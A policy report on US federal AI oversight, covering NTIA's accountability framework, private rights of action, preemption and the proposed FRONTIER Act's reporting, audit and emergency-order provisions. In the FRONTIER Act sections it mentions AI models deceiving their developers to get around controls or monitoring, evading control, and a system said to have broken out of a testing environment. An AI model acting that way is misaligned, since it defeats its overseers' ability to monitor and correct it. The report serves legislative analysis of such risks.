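# Federal Oversight of AI in the United States: Narrow Reporting Duties, Broader Regulation and the Private Right of Action

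## What can hold an AI developer to account in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Companies that train AI models there are subject to older federal statutes, newer state ones, and the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. Congress is debating what to add. Some members want a narrow reporting law that would require the largest developers to disclose and report on catastrophic risk, and do little else. Others want broader regulation that would cover more kinds of harm or demand more than disclosure. A further proposal, compatible with either, is a private right of action, which would let a private person sue someone who breaks the statute.

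All of this assumes some idea of what it means to hold a developer to account. The federal government made a long attempt to work that out in 2023 and 2024. That attempt has ended, but its terms are still useful.

### Information, evaluation and consequences

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability and received more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and nearly half of those came from industry. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published in March 2024, described accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information: documentation of a model, disclosures about its testing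 and limitations, and access for outsiders who need to examine it. The second is independent evaluation, in which outsiders use that information to check the developer's claims through audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The third is consequences based on the evaluators' findings, which may be legal liability, regulation or lost business.

The links depend on one another. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) states in its introduction, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Suppose a developer publishes a test result showing that its new model is much better than the last at breaking into computer networks. If no outsider can check the test, and no regulator, court or customer can act on the result, publication changes little. Courts also depend on disclosure, because without records of how a developer tested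 its model, a court will struggle to tell whether the company was careless or unlucky.

Goodman made eight recommendations on behalf of the agency. The most demanding was for federal agencies to require independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems where needed, in some cases before release. Another was for the government to build up central capacity for tasks such as keeping registers of AI incidents and audits. The advice on liability was more tentative, calling for agencies to work with interested parties on how existing rules apply to AI and on supplementing them if necessary. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* set out questions that remain open. Do existing civil rights, consumer protection, labour and contract laws deal adequately with AI harms? Should a company that reports its own incidents be protected from liability if it meets stated conditions, an arrangement known as a safe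 harbour?

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the NTIA report in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), arguing that the country should hire AI engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-moving technology. The NTIA report was advisory and placed no duty on any company, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on which much of it built. The three-link chain is still useful for checking which links a proposed bill supplies and which it leaves to others.

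### Who imposes the consequences

NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) lists liability, regulatory enforcement and the market as the structures that turn information into consequences. Outside the market, those consequences can come from private plaintiffs or from public enforcement, which means enforcement by a federal agency, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general.

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and Congress has given none of them a general mandate over AI developers. Several can still act against developers under their existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, so it can act against an AI company that misleads customers about what its product does. In 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the federal regulators for employment discrimination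 and consumer finance issued a joint statement, which NTIA cited, committing to enforce existing law where automated systems discriminate. But the agencies can enforce only what existing statutes require. A law against deceptive advertising, for example, does not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report a near miss.

Attorneys general have broader responsibilities. The US Attorney General heads the Justice Department, which brings criminal and civil cases for the federal government. Each state also has an attorney general, elected in most states, who enforces that state's laws and need not share the president's priorities. Congress can authorize state attorneys general to enforce federal law as well. For example, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets them sue in federal court on behalf of their residents.

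Private plaintiffs have two separate routes to court. The first is a tort claim. A tort is a wrong, usually defined by state court decisions, for which the injured person can claim damages. Negligence is a familiar example. A person can sue for negligence without any new statute, but she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm), that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates.

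The other route is a private right of action, which lets a plaintiff sue under a statute. The statute sets out what the company must do, so she does not have to persuade a court that the duty exists. Some statutes also provide for statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation that the defendant owes without proof of the size of the loss.

Suppose a federal statute requires AI developers to report serious security incidents within three days. A developer keeps quiet about one, and a month later criminals exploit the same weakness to shut down a hospital's computers. If the statute includes a private right of action for parties in the hospital's position, the hospital can sue over the missing report, though it may still have to show that a timely report would have prevented the loss. If the statute provides only for public enforcement, an agency may fine the developer, but the hospital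 cannot sue under the statute. The hospital can still sue in tort, but it must convince a court that the developer owed a duty to a hospital it may never have dealt with. The developer's violation of the statute might help that claim, because courts in many states treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself or as evidence of negligence.

### When Congress is silent

A statute may create a duty without mentioning private lawsuits. In the 1960s the Supreme Court was fairly willing to infer a right to sue if that would serve the statute's purpose. It has since become reluctant to do so, and the leading case is *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

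Alabama gave its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval sued under a Justice Department regulation that barred recipients of federal money from running programmes in ways that had a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. The regulation was based on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in which section 601 bans discrimination in federally funded programmes and section 602 directs agencies to issue rules carrying out the ban. The Supreme Court took it as settled that individuals could sue under section 601 for intentional discrimination. But the regulation forbade conduct that section 601 permits, so the right to enforce section 601 did not cover it. Any right to sue had to come from section 602, which deals with what agencies may do, including how they may cut off funds. The majority found nothing in that section to show that Congress meant individuals to sue as well, and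 Sandoval lost by five votes to four. The Court's official summary, in Pepperdine's *Constitutional Law Cases*, gives the general rule that "private rights of action to enforce federal law must be created by Congress."

*Justice Scalia Implied Rights of Action and Historical Practice* (2025) separates two propositions in the decision: that the intent of Congress determines whether a plaintiff can sue over the violation of a federal statute, and that judges look for that intent by a textual method. Critics reply, according to the same article, that historical practice refutes the idea that legislative intent should decide the matter. The criticism is awkward for Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion and held that courts should settle questions of judicial power by historical understanding. The rule still stands, though, and anyone drafting an AI bill has to assume it will continue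 to. If the bill gives enforcement to an agency and omits private suits, a federal court will very probably conclude that injured people cannot sue under it. Supporters of private enforcement therefore need to get a right to sue into the bill's text.

A federal statute's silence on private lawsuits does not by itself take away the tort claims that people already have under state law. Preemption can take them away. Federal law preempts state law, including court-made tort rules, when Congress expressly provides for it or when the two conflict. Drafters limit preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate AI's use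 and deployment.

### Four choices behind "light-touch" and "mandatory"

A light-touch approach to AI keeps federal duties few and narrow and leaves existing law to deal with other harms. Its opposite is extensive regulation. Whether rules are mandatory or voluntary is a different question, so the argument in Congress is not simply between a light-touch approach and mandatory rules. Legislators have four separate things to decide.

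Lawmakers must decide whether a duty is binding. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary too. A company can ignore such a framework without breaking the law, which is the flexibility Omaar was defending. A narrow reporting law is mandatory, even though it is light-touch. The main House example, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers few subjects, but developers within its scope could not opt out.

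Goodman's list of AI risks included false outputs, unlawful discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy as well as threats to safety and security. A law whose duty covers only catastrophes leaves most of these risks to other statutes and the courts. That may be sensible or may leave a large gap, depending on how well those other laws work.

Accountability measures also differ in timing. An audit before release is meant to catch a danger while the developer can still fix it. A court awards damages after somebody has suffered harm, though the prospect of paying them may make a developer more careful beforehand. Incident reporting falls somewhere between the two, since it starts after something has gone wrong and aims to prevent a repetition. A legislature can use all of these together. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes the Maryland senator's proposal to combine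 mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies with liability for the risks their products create.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the duty, and the breadth of a law is a poor guide to whether private parties can do so. The Federal Trade Commission Act reaches most of the economy, yet a deceived customer cannot sue under it. By contrast, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026 deals with a single harm and relies on private suits. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue individuals who knowingly produce or distribute them.

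The choices are separate, but they affect each other. NTIA expected litigators and courts to be among those who would act on disclosed information. A statute that only requires developers to publish safety documents may therefore strengthen tort claims, even if it doesn't mention them, because a plaintiff's lawyer can compare what the company wrote with what it did. If federal law preempts those claims, the disclosure duty loses one of its main uses.

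### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed no general AI statute by early December 2026. Just before the midterm elections, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that only a weak measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the vote. Members had by then introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Those pending include the FRONTIER Act in the House, the digital forgeries bill that has passed only the Senate, several proposals on developer liability, and an AI bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The two senators were pressing for a vote in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Any bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends on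 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In a letter of 19 November complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) put the party's likely strength there at up to 56 of the 100 seats. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, so a new federal law will need either his acquiescence or a good many Republican votes. Two Democrats and a Republican are laying some bipartisan groundwork by launching a House caucus on AI safety, according to *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026).

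## What would a narrow federal reporting law require?

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is the closest thing to a narrow reporting law now before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it the same day to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

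Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties to disclose and report on catastrophic risk. The bill would go beyond reporting by having outside bodies judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are good enough, and by letting the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop using a model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and write the detailed rules, most of them within 180 days of enactment.

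### Which companies and which dangers

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | A public report at each release; incident reports |
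| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government |

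The count of computing operations includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the money totals include affiliated companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the bill, argued in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that covering only companies that spend heavily on AI spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

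A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both the spending threshold and the revenue threshold. The spending threshold alone would spare small companies, so the revenue threshold mainly exempts rich laboratories that sell very little. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, even if it used very capable models in-house.

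The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in efficiency, but can only raise them. If more efficient training methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The law would cover few dangers. It would define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds. The model might give somebody help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person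 did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Under the single-incident rule, if criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, a court might treat the $2 billion loss as 100,000 separate incidents. Biased hiring software and a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself clearly fall outside the definition.

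### What developers would publish and report

A large developer would have to write a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework would have to cover the danger thresholds the company uses, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It would be due one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

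The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which gives this duty more force than a duty only to publish. A company that published a promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then skipped the test to meet a launch date, would break federal law. But it could legally weaken the promise beforehand. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes a justification within 30 days of a significant change and still meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. How much the frameworks bind developers therefore depends heavily on those requirements, which nobody has written yet.

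The developer must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor has no duty to assess whether the framework itself is adequate. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

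Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part. The bill doesn't require a waiting period or government approval for the release. The report only has to include assessments that the developer made under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it might have no assessments to report.

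Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their own "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last exception could cover much of what an outside expert would want to see. Developers must describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. They must not knowingly mislead readers of a release report, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

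Release reports do not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. A large developer must therefore also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models every three months, unless the two agree on another reasonable schedule.

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. A frontier developer has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, which means any of the following:

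- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether the developer must also report to the Under Secretary, because the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule.

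The bill requires a developer to report a theft of weights or a loss of control even if no one has been hurt, but it never defines "loss of control". In the sponsors' announcement, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin complained that one of the country's most advanced systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and called this exactly the kind of incident that should not stay behind closed doors. Her own bill might not have required a report, because if the developer shut the system down within minutes, its lawyers could argue that it never lost control. The reporting deadline also runs only from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so for a company with poor monitoring it may never start.

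The public would see little of this reporting. Incident reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Congress would get an anonymized yearly summary starting in 2028. Members of the public could also submit incident reports, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only those from developers.

Finally, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its identity, owners and contacts, and paying a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a company on safety grounds, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

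### An outside judgment on the safeguards

For very large developers, the IVO assesses whether the safeguards are adequate, which the yearly auditor does not do. It evaluates the company's framework, governance, monitoring and response to identified risks, including risks from internal use. It reports as often as it thinks necessary, and at least every six months.

The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to do the work, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. If no suitable organisation comes forward, the duty never begins. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this risk, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

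After each assessment, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the Under Secretary must have the developer's formal response, including this opinion, and the public must have a redacted copy of the original assessment. If the IVO later learns something that undermines its findings, it has seven days to report again.

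The standard throughout is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, an assessor would multiply the probability of each disaster by the damage it would do, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits.

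A hypothetical example shows how lenient that could be. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a further safeguard, costing $100 million, would halve the chance of the attack. It would save $5 billion in expected losses, 50 times its cost, but the test wouldn't require it because the model already passes. Negligence law tends to be stricter, since a court can ask whether the missing precaution was worth taking. The bill also gives no guidance on whose benefits count, how to put a value on deaths, or how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The Under Secretary could fill some of these gaps through the licensing rules, and an IVO could set a more demanding method in the plan it must submit for approval. But as written,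 the test could justify releasing a very dangerous model if its expected profits were large enough.

The bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations, even after a bad assessment. It mentions "corrective action obligations" in passing and requires the Under Secretary to make rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", so Commerce might try to create such a duty by regulation. The penalty clause covers failure to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its findings, but it does not clearly cover refusal to follow its advice.

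The IVO has a strong reason to raise problems. It must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the developer picks the IVO and can presumably replace it. The bill leaves the detailed rules on independence and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

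### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. This power applies to frontier developers of every size.

The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can request a hearing within the first 10 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must then make a written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly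 with a new finding each time. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in large part on its outputs.

Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to an order, and it can set aside a final order only on the usual grounds for overturning agency action, such as that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. A Secretary could therefore keep a product off the market for a month and a half and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. The bill does bar the Secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

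The trigger for suspending a model is also loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of disaster. Read literally, this might let the Secretary suspend a model whose dangers are real but not near. The ordinary meaning of "imminent" favors a narrower reading, and the courts would have to decide which one applies.

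The same section would limit the federal government by making emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company facing such a restriction under some other law could ask a court to block it.

### Who could enforce it

The Under Secretary would read the reports but could not fine a company for failing to report. The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, would have to sue. Either could ask a court for a penalty and an injunction ordering the company to comply.

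The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for most duties, and each day counts as a new violation. A company could owe up to $10 million for filing an incident report 10 days late, and up to $365 million for withholding a framework for a year. A single false statement might cost no more than $1 million, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

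Emergency orders carry far heavier penalties, up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully violates one also faces criminal fines and up to 10 years in prison. Only the US Attorney General can enforce these orders.

State attorneys general can partly make up for a passive Justice Department by bringing their own suits. However, the US Attorney General can intervene in a state's case, and a federal suit over the same violations puts the state's suit on hold. The state can resume if the federal suit ends without a binding decision on the merits, but a weak federal settlement that binds the parties might also end the state's case.

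The FRONTIER Act would let private parties sue in two situations. People who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of people injured or killed, could sue an IVO for willful misconduct. Developers could sue the federal government over a final emergency order or an unauthorized restriction. The text contains no private right of action against a developer.

Even the claim against an IVO would be very hard to win. The claim is an exception to a broad grant of immunity, and the bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff must show, among other things, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, so even serious carelessness is not enough. She must prove her case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and she cannot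 demand the IVO's internal documents until it has had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules wins automatically.

After *Sandoval*, courts would be very unlikely to infer a right to sue developers, and the bill sets aside no penalty money for victims. A victim such as the hospital in the earlier example would therefore need a tort claim to get compensation, to the extent that the bill's preemption clause allows one.

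### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of that proposal on 4 June 2026 to gather feedback before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists provisions on school curricula, notices of AI-related layoffs, prizes for labour market forecasts, and liquid cooling in data centres. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is confined to frontier models.

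The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) shows how much the frontier provisions themselves changed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Over $50 million in revenue the previous year | No minimum revenue |
| Who must have an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
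| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No fixed schedule | Every three months, unless agreed otherwise |
| Emergency orders | None in the frontier provisions | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with a right to sue the employer | None |
| Duration of the transparency and IVO duties | Three years | No end date |
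| Funding | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | No sum authorized |

Many of the changes brought the bill closer to existing state laws on frontier AI. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June draft by the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out several differences from those laws. The draft had a revenue minimum for the lowest tier and no single-incident rule. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not include models deceiving their developers. It also allowed more time for reports than New York or Illinois and did not require ownership filings. The July bill changed all five.

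The July bill also loosened some requirements. The June draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which could have included a safeguard that failed without causing harm. A regulator might want to hear about such near misses, but the July bill dropped the provision. Under the June draft, an IVO would have examined both compliance and adequacy at every large developer twice a year. Under the July bill, fewer companies would need an IVO, and those outside the top tier would get only a yearly check on whether they had followed their own frameworks.

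The July bill also appears to provide too little funding. The June draft gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, and authorized money for it. The July bill would require a new Under Secretary to license IVOs, write several sets of rules and review every developer's incident reports, but the only fees it provides for would cover the cost of registration. Congress could supply the money separately, but if it doesn't, reports might go unread.

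The loss of whistleblower protection may matter most. The June draft barred employers from punishing workers, contractors and former workers for reporting what they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal AI law to the authorities, Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court before a jury. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to force workers into private arbitration. This was a private right of action against AI companies, but it belonged to their workers, not to people harmed by their products.

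The July bill relies heavily on companies to disclose events that only insiders can see, such as a model deceiving its developer or a risky internal use. An engineer who knew that her employer had hidden such an incident could report it confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect her job if the company found out. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* noted that the FRONTIER Act supplies text for only one part of the June draft. The sponsors could therefore still put whistleblower protection in another bill, but that bill would also have to pass.

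### A lighter bill from 2023

The FRONTIER Act looks demanding compared with S. 3312, an earlier bipartisan bill. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced that bill with four other senators in November 2023. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) sorted AI systems by use. Systems designed to make significant decisions about housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance counted as "high-impact" if they posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. A company would have had to send the Commerce Department a report on such a system's design and safety plans before putting it into use and every year afterwards. "Critical-impact" systems posed similar risks in areas such as criminal justice, the operation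 of critical infrastructure, and the collection of biometric data without consent. These would have needed a fuller risk assessment and had to meet federal testing standards. Most of the duties would have fallen on the companies using the systems. Developers would mainly have had to give those companies the information they needed to comply.

The bill covered everyday harms that the FRONTIER Act does not, but it provided for little oversight. Companies would have certified their own compliance with the testing standards, with no outside auditor. A company would have had to finish its risk assessment at least 30 days before making a critical-impact system public, but would then have had 90 days to send Commerce a report on it. The government could therefore have learned of a serious risk two months after the public began using the system. Even if the report had arrived before the release,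 the bill expressly barred the Secretary from blocking the system on the basis of its review. Companies could also have withheld trade secrets and confidential business information from the government.

The usual penalty was the greater of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved. The Secretary could ban a company from deploying a critical-impact system, but only after finding an intentional violation. The Attorney General could sue if the Secretary referred a case. State attorneys general had no role in enforcement, and people harmed by a system had no right to sue under the bill.

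## Why limit federal duties to catastrophic risk?

Most people who favour a light-touch approach would agree with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that new federal duties should not extend to everyday harms. The two groups disagree about whether Congress should impose new duties to address catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration wants very few new federal duties of any kind, as do three think tanks: the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the R Street Institute and the American Action Forum. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create any new federal body to make rules for AI. The White House would, however, require services likely to attract minors to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. On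 frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It proposes no duty to report catastrophic risk, so a law that followed its advice closely would differ greatly from the FRONTIER Act.

The other group accepts new duties if they apply to the largest developers and address the most serious dangers. It includes the bill's sponsors and some of the companies the bill would cover. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued for exempting small developers to avoid burdening start-ups. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

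Much of the case for light regulation concerns the limits of lawmakers' knowledge, the cost of compliance and the reach of existing law. These are reasons to impose few duties, but justifying a focus on catastrophes requires a separate argument about what markets and states do badly.

### Waiting until lawmakers know more

The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, written for the White House science office, makes the most developed case for waiting. Nobody knows yet how people will use AI, so a detailed rule written now will rest on guesses, and it may be hard to remove once companies have built their businesses around it. Waiting has what economists call option value, because the legislature keeps the chance to write a better rule later.

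Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a rule would cost $4 billion a year, with an even chance of preventing $10 billion a year in harm or preventing nothing. If Congress enacts it now and never repeals it, the expected net gain is $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over ten years. If Congress instead waits a year, finds out whether the rule works and enacts it only if it does, the expected net gain is $3 billion in each of the remaining nine years, or $27 billion. But if Congress could enact the rule now and repeal it after a year if it failed, the expected net gain would be $28 billion, slightly more than from waiting.

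The argument therefore depends on bad laws being hard to undo. That is a fair assumption about Congress, but ICLE also recommends expiry dates and regular reviews for future AI rules, which would make bad rules easier to undo. The example also assumes that the harm suffered during the wait is bearable. If the harm might be an engineered pandemic, delay can eliminate options too.

ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of space tourists until it had more flights to learn from, unless there was a serious incident. Congress has since extended the ban. ICLE describes it as running to 2023, while Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street, gives its expiry date as 2028 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Thierer wants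 a similar "learning period" during which federal, state and local governments could not adopt certain new AI rules. The extensions suggest that an AI learning period could last much longer than planned.

The precedent also supports less than its advocates want. As ICLE itself explains, the FAA continued to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards for the general public. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and they remained liable in tort. Only the passengers, who had agreed to the danger, went without safety rules. Victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would be like the people on the ground, who kept their protection, so the space law is a better model for something like the FRONTIER Act than for having no frontier rules at all.

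Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to accept a version of the case for waiting. He writes in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that he first backed transparency laws because they would let the public and scientists see risks as they emerged, and the evidence could then guide more precise legislation. He now thinks that "the risks are clearly here" and wants binding regulation of the kind that applies to cars, aircraft and drugs. A defender of waiting can reply that lawmakers may know a danger exists without knowing which safeguard works. That is a good reason to avoid writing technical standards into a statute, but not to oppose reporting, since lawmakers who don't require information may learn very little while they wait.

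Uncertainty could also be a reason to let an agency write and revise the rules. The FRONTIER Act does this, but a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices, and that Politico published in October 2026, does not. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, even though the draft would displace state laws on frontier AI. Any improvement would need another act of Congress. ICLE distrusts agencies because a failed regulation stays in force until somebody repeals it, while a failed product disappears when customers stop buying it.

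### Rules that miss their targets

ICLE argues that broad rules tend to produce "targeting errors", in which they forbid useful things and still fail to prevent the harms that matter. Its examples mostly come from rules that predate modern AI. Federal car safety standards assume a human driver, so General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020, before any decision. The rules had delayed the car without anyone establishing whether it was safe.

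California's privacy agency proposed to define AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Kristian Stout warns that definitions like this could cover ordinary spreadsheet analysis and routine marketing (Stout 2025, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*). Thierer similarly complains that state bills on discrimination inconsistently define terms such as "high-risk" and "reasonable care".

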